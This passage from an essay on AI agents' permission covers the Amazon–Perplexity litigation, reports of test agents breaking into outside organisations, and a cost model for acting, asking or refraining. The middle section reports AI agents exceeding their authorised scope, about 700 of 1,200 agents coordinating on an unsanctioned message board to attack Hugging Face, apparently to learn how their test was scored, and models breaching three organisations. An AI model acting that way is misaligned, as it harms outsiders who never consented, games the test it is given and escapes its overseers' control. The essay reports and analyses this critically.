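The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking law applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The assistant takes pictures of the browser on the shopper's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions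 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users.

So the court held that Perplexity was probably not the party that needed Amazon's permission under this statute, not that a shopper's permission is enough. The judges confined the ruling to the anti-hacking law and a similar California law, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. They also left open whether the result would differ for an AI company that controls its agent more closely or connects to a shop directly.

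The ruling treats the assistant as the shopper's instrument, which means it needs no access of its own, though she may still lack permission to use it. If it were her delegate, she could give it no more access than she had herself. Amazon's terms could exclude the assistant in either case, and the distinction mainly affects who is responsible for a breach.

Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that can choose whether to work with a delivery app (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The comparison is reasonable where an agent puts demands on Amazon's own systems, but less convincing for the choice of what to buy. A shop could hardly complain about a customer bringing a friend to help her choose a kettle. Amazon argued that it would be harmed because the assistant might not find the best product or price, but the judges thought this argument weak. It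 concerns the assistant's competence at a purchase that is the shopper's to make. Perplexity says that Amazon dislikes agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, sees problems on both sides. If every website can enforce its own conditions of entry, people may break the law by visiting a site without researching it first. But owners need some power to keep unwanted software out, if only to stop attacks, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. The judges said there was little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents, so they were setting the limits of an agent's permission at least as much as finding them.

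Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. Muse's users now see a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" breaks the conditions they agreed to.

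In the latest ruling, at the start of December, a federal judge in California cut some of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Given the appeals court's reasoning, the outcome may depend largely on whether the assistant on those devices connects to Amazon through the user or directly. No court has yet given a final judgement on whether the shopper's permission is enough.

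### Tests that reached outsiders

Amazon had terms of service and a relationship with the shopper, but an agent can also act against a company that has no part in its task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

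OpenAI had permitted the agents to take the test, but Hugging Face had not permitted them to enter its systems, and OpenAI could not do so on its behalf. Not even OpenAI had permitted the message board. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Even if that helped the agents with their task, it could not extend their permission to Hugging Face's computers. Similarly, a shipmaster who must deliver a cargo on time may move it to another ship without asking the cargo's owner, but he may not take someone else's ship to do it.

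Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models had Anthropic's permission for the tests but no permission from the organisations.

The misconfiguration affects who is to blame. If a test's instructions wrongly include an outsider's computer, an agent that attacks it may be doing what its principal asked. The principal gave permission it had no right to give, like the joint owner who lends out an item after the other owner has sold it. If the instructions exclude the computer and the agent attacks it anyway, the agent has also exceeded the permission its principal gave. The outsider gave no permission in either case, but better instructions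 could prevent only the first.

OpenAI's decision to shelve its model GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the second kind of failure. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI dropped a planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had permitted the work inside that scope, but not whatever the model did beyond it. As the principal, OpenAI reviewed the model's conduct before the public could use it. Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's case had no chance to object beforehand.

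These reports show that a principal's permission, even when it is real and well informed, may be only part of what an act requires. We can't tell from them how often agents exceed their permission, because companies notice and disclose only some cases.

### Act, ask or refrain

Sometimes an agent has reason to doubt whether an act is permitted. Suppose an office assistant program assigned to clear old drafts from a shared drive finds a folder of drafts with another team's name on it. It can delete the folder on the guess that this is permitted, ask someone, or leave the folder alone.

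Let *p* be the probability that the assistant may delete the folder. If it may, leaving the folder alone wastes *b*, the benefit of a tidy drive. If it may not, deleting the folder does harm *h*. Asking costs *k* in time and attention, and for simplicity the answer is always right. The expected costs are then

- (1 − *p*)*h* for acting,
- *k* for asking,
- *pb* for refraining.

With invented figures of £10 for *b*, £2,000 for *h* and £5 for *k*, each rule is sometimes the cheapest.

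| Probability that the act is permitted | Act | Ask | Refrain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | £1,400 | £5 | £3 | Refrain |
| 90 per cent | £200 | £5 | £9 | Ask |
| 99.9 per cent | £2 | £5 | £9.99 | Act |

The assistant should ask whenever *p* is between 50 and 99.75 per cent. The range is wide because a wrong deletion costs much more than a question. If the assistant could move the folder to a bin that anyone could recover it from, *h* might fall to £20. Acting at 90 per cent would then cost £2 on average, which is less than asking. Zhu and Cai similarly say that people should have evidence of safe recovery, among other things, before they let an agent do more.

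Asking forty questions a day at £5 each would cost £200, and people don't read the fortieth as carefully as the first. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests for approval grant broad permission just to stop the interruptions. Because always asking can therefore produce the excess access it was meant to prevent, Bucci and colleagues would match the checks to the consequences of each act. The assistant also has to ask the right person. To delete the other team's folder, it needs that team's permission, which its owner can't give, just as the shopper can't answer for Amazon.

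Sometimes nobody can confirm in time that an act is permitted. Bucci and colleagues recommend that systems then refuse by default, except where someone has designed and justified an exception beforehand, such as emergency access. For example, if the network fails and a hospital's drug cabinet can't check a nurse's permission, staying locked protects the drugs but could kill a patient. Stopping halfway through a task can also do harm. An assistant that stops after moving half of a set of accounts may leave both copies useless.

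A more basic limitation of the calculation is that it adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. The assistant's owner gets most of the benefit of a tidy drive, while the other team bears the loss if the guess is wrong. The owner may accept that risk for her own files but not for the other team's. If the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure and turns out to be wrong, it has still deleted the folder without permission, though the mistake may be easy to forgive. Its confidence would give it permission only if the team had agreed in advance that it may act when it is that sure.

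An agent can't entirely avoid ruling on its own permission, because it has to decide when it is unsure enough to ask. The arbitrator's position is tolerable because a court can review his ruling, and the agent's rulings must be open to review too. Shajari's check at the point of payment partly meets this condition, since a separate component can stop the agent. But review after the event is of limited use when nobody can undo the act. If the assistant has permanently deleted the folder, the other team can get an apology or compensation but can't get its drafts back. Before an act like that, someone other than the agent has to check that it is permitted, including that everyone whose permission is needed has given it.
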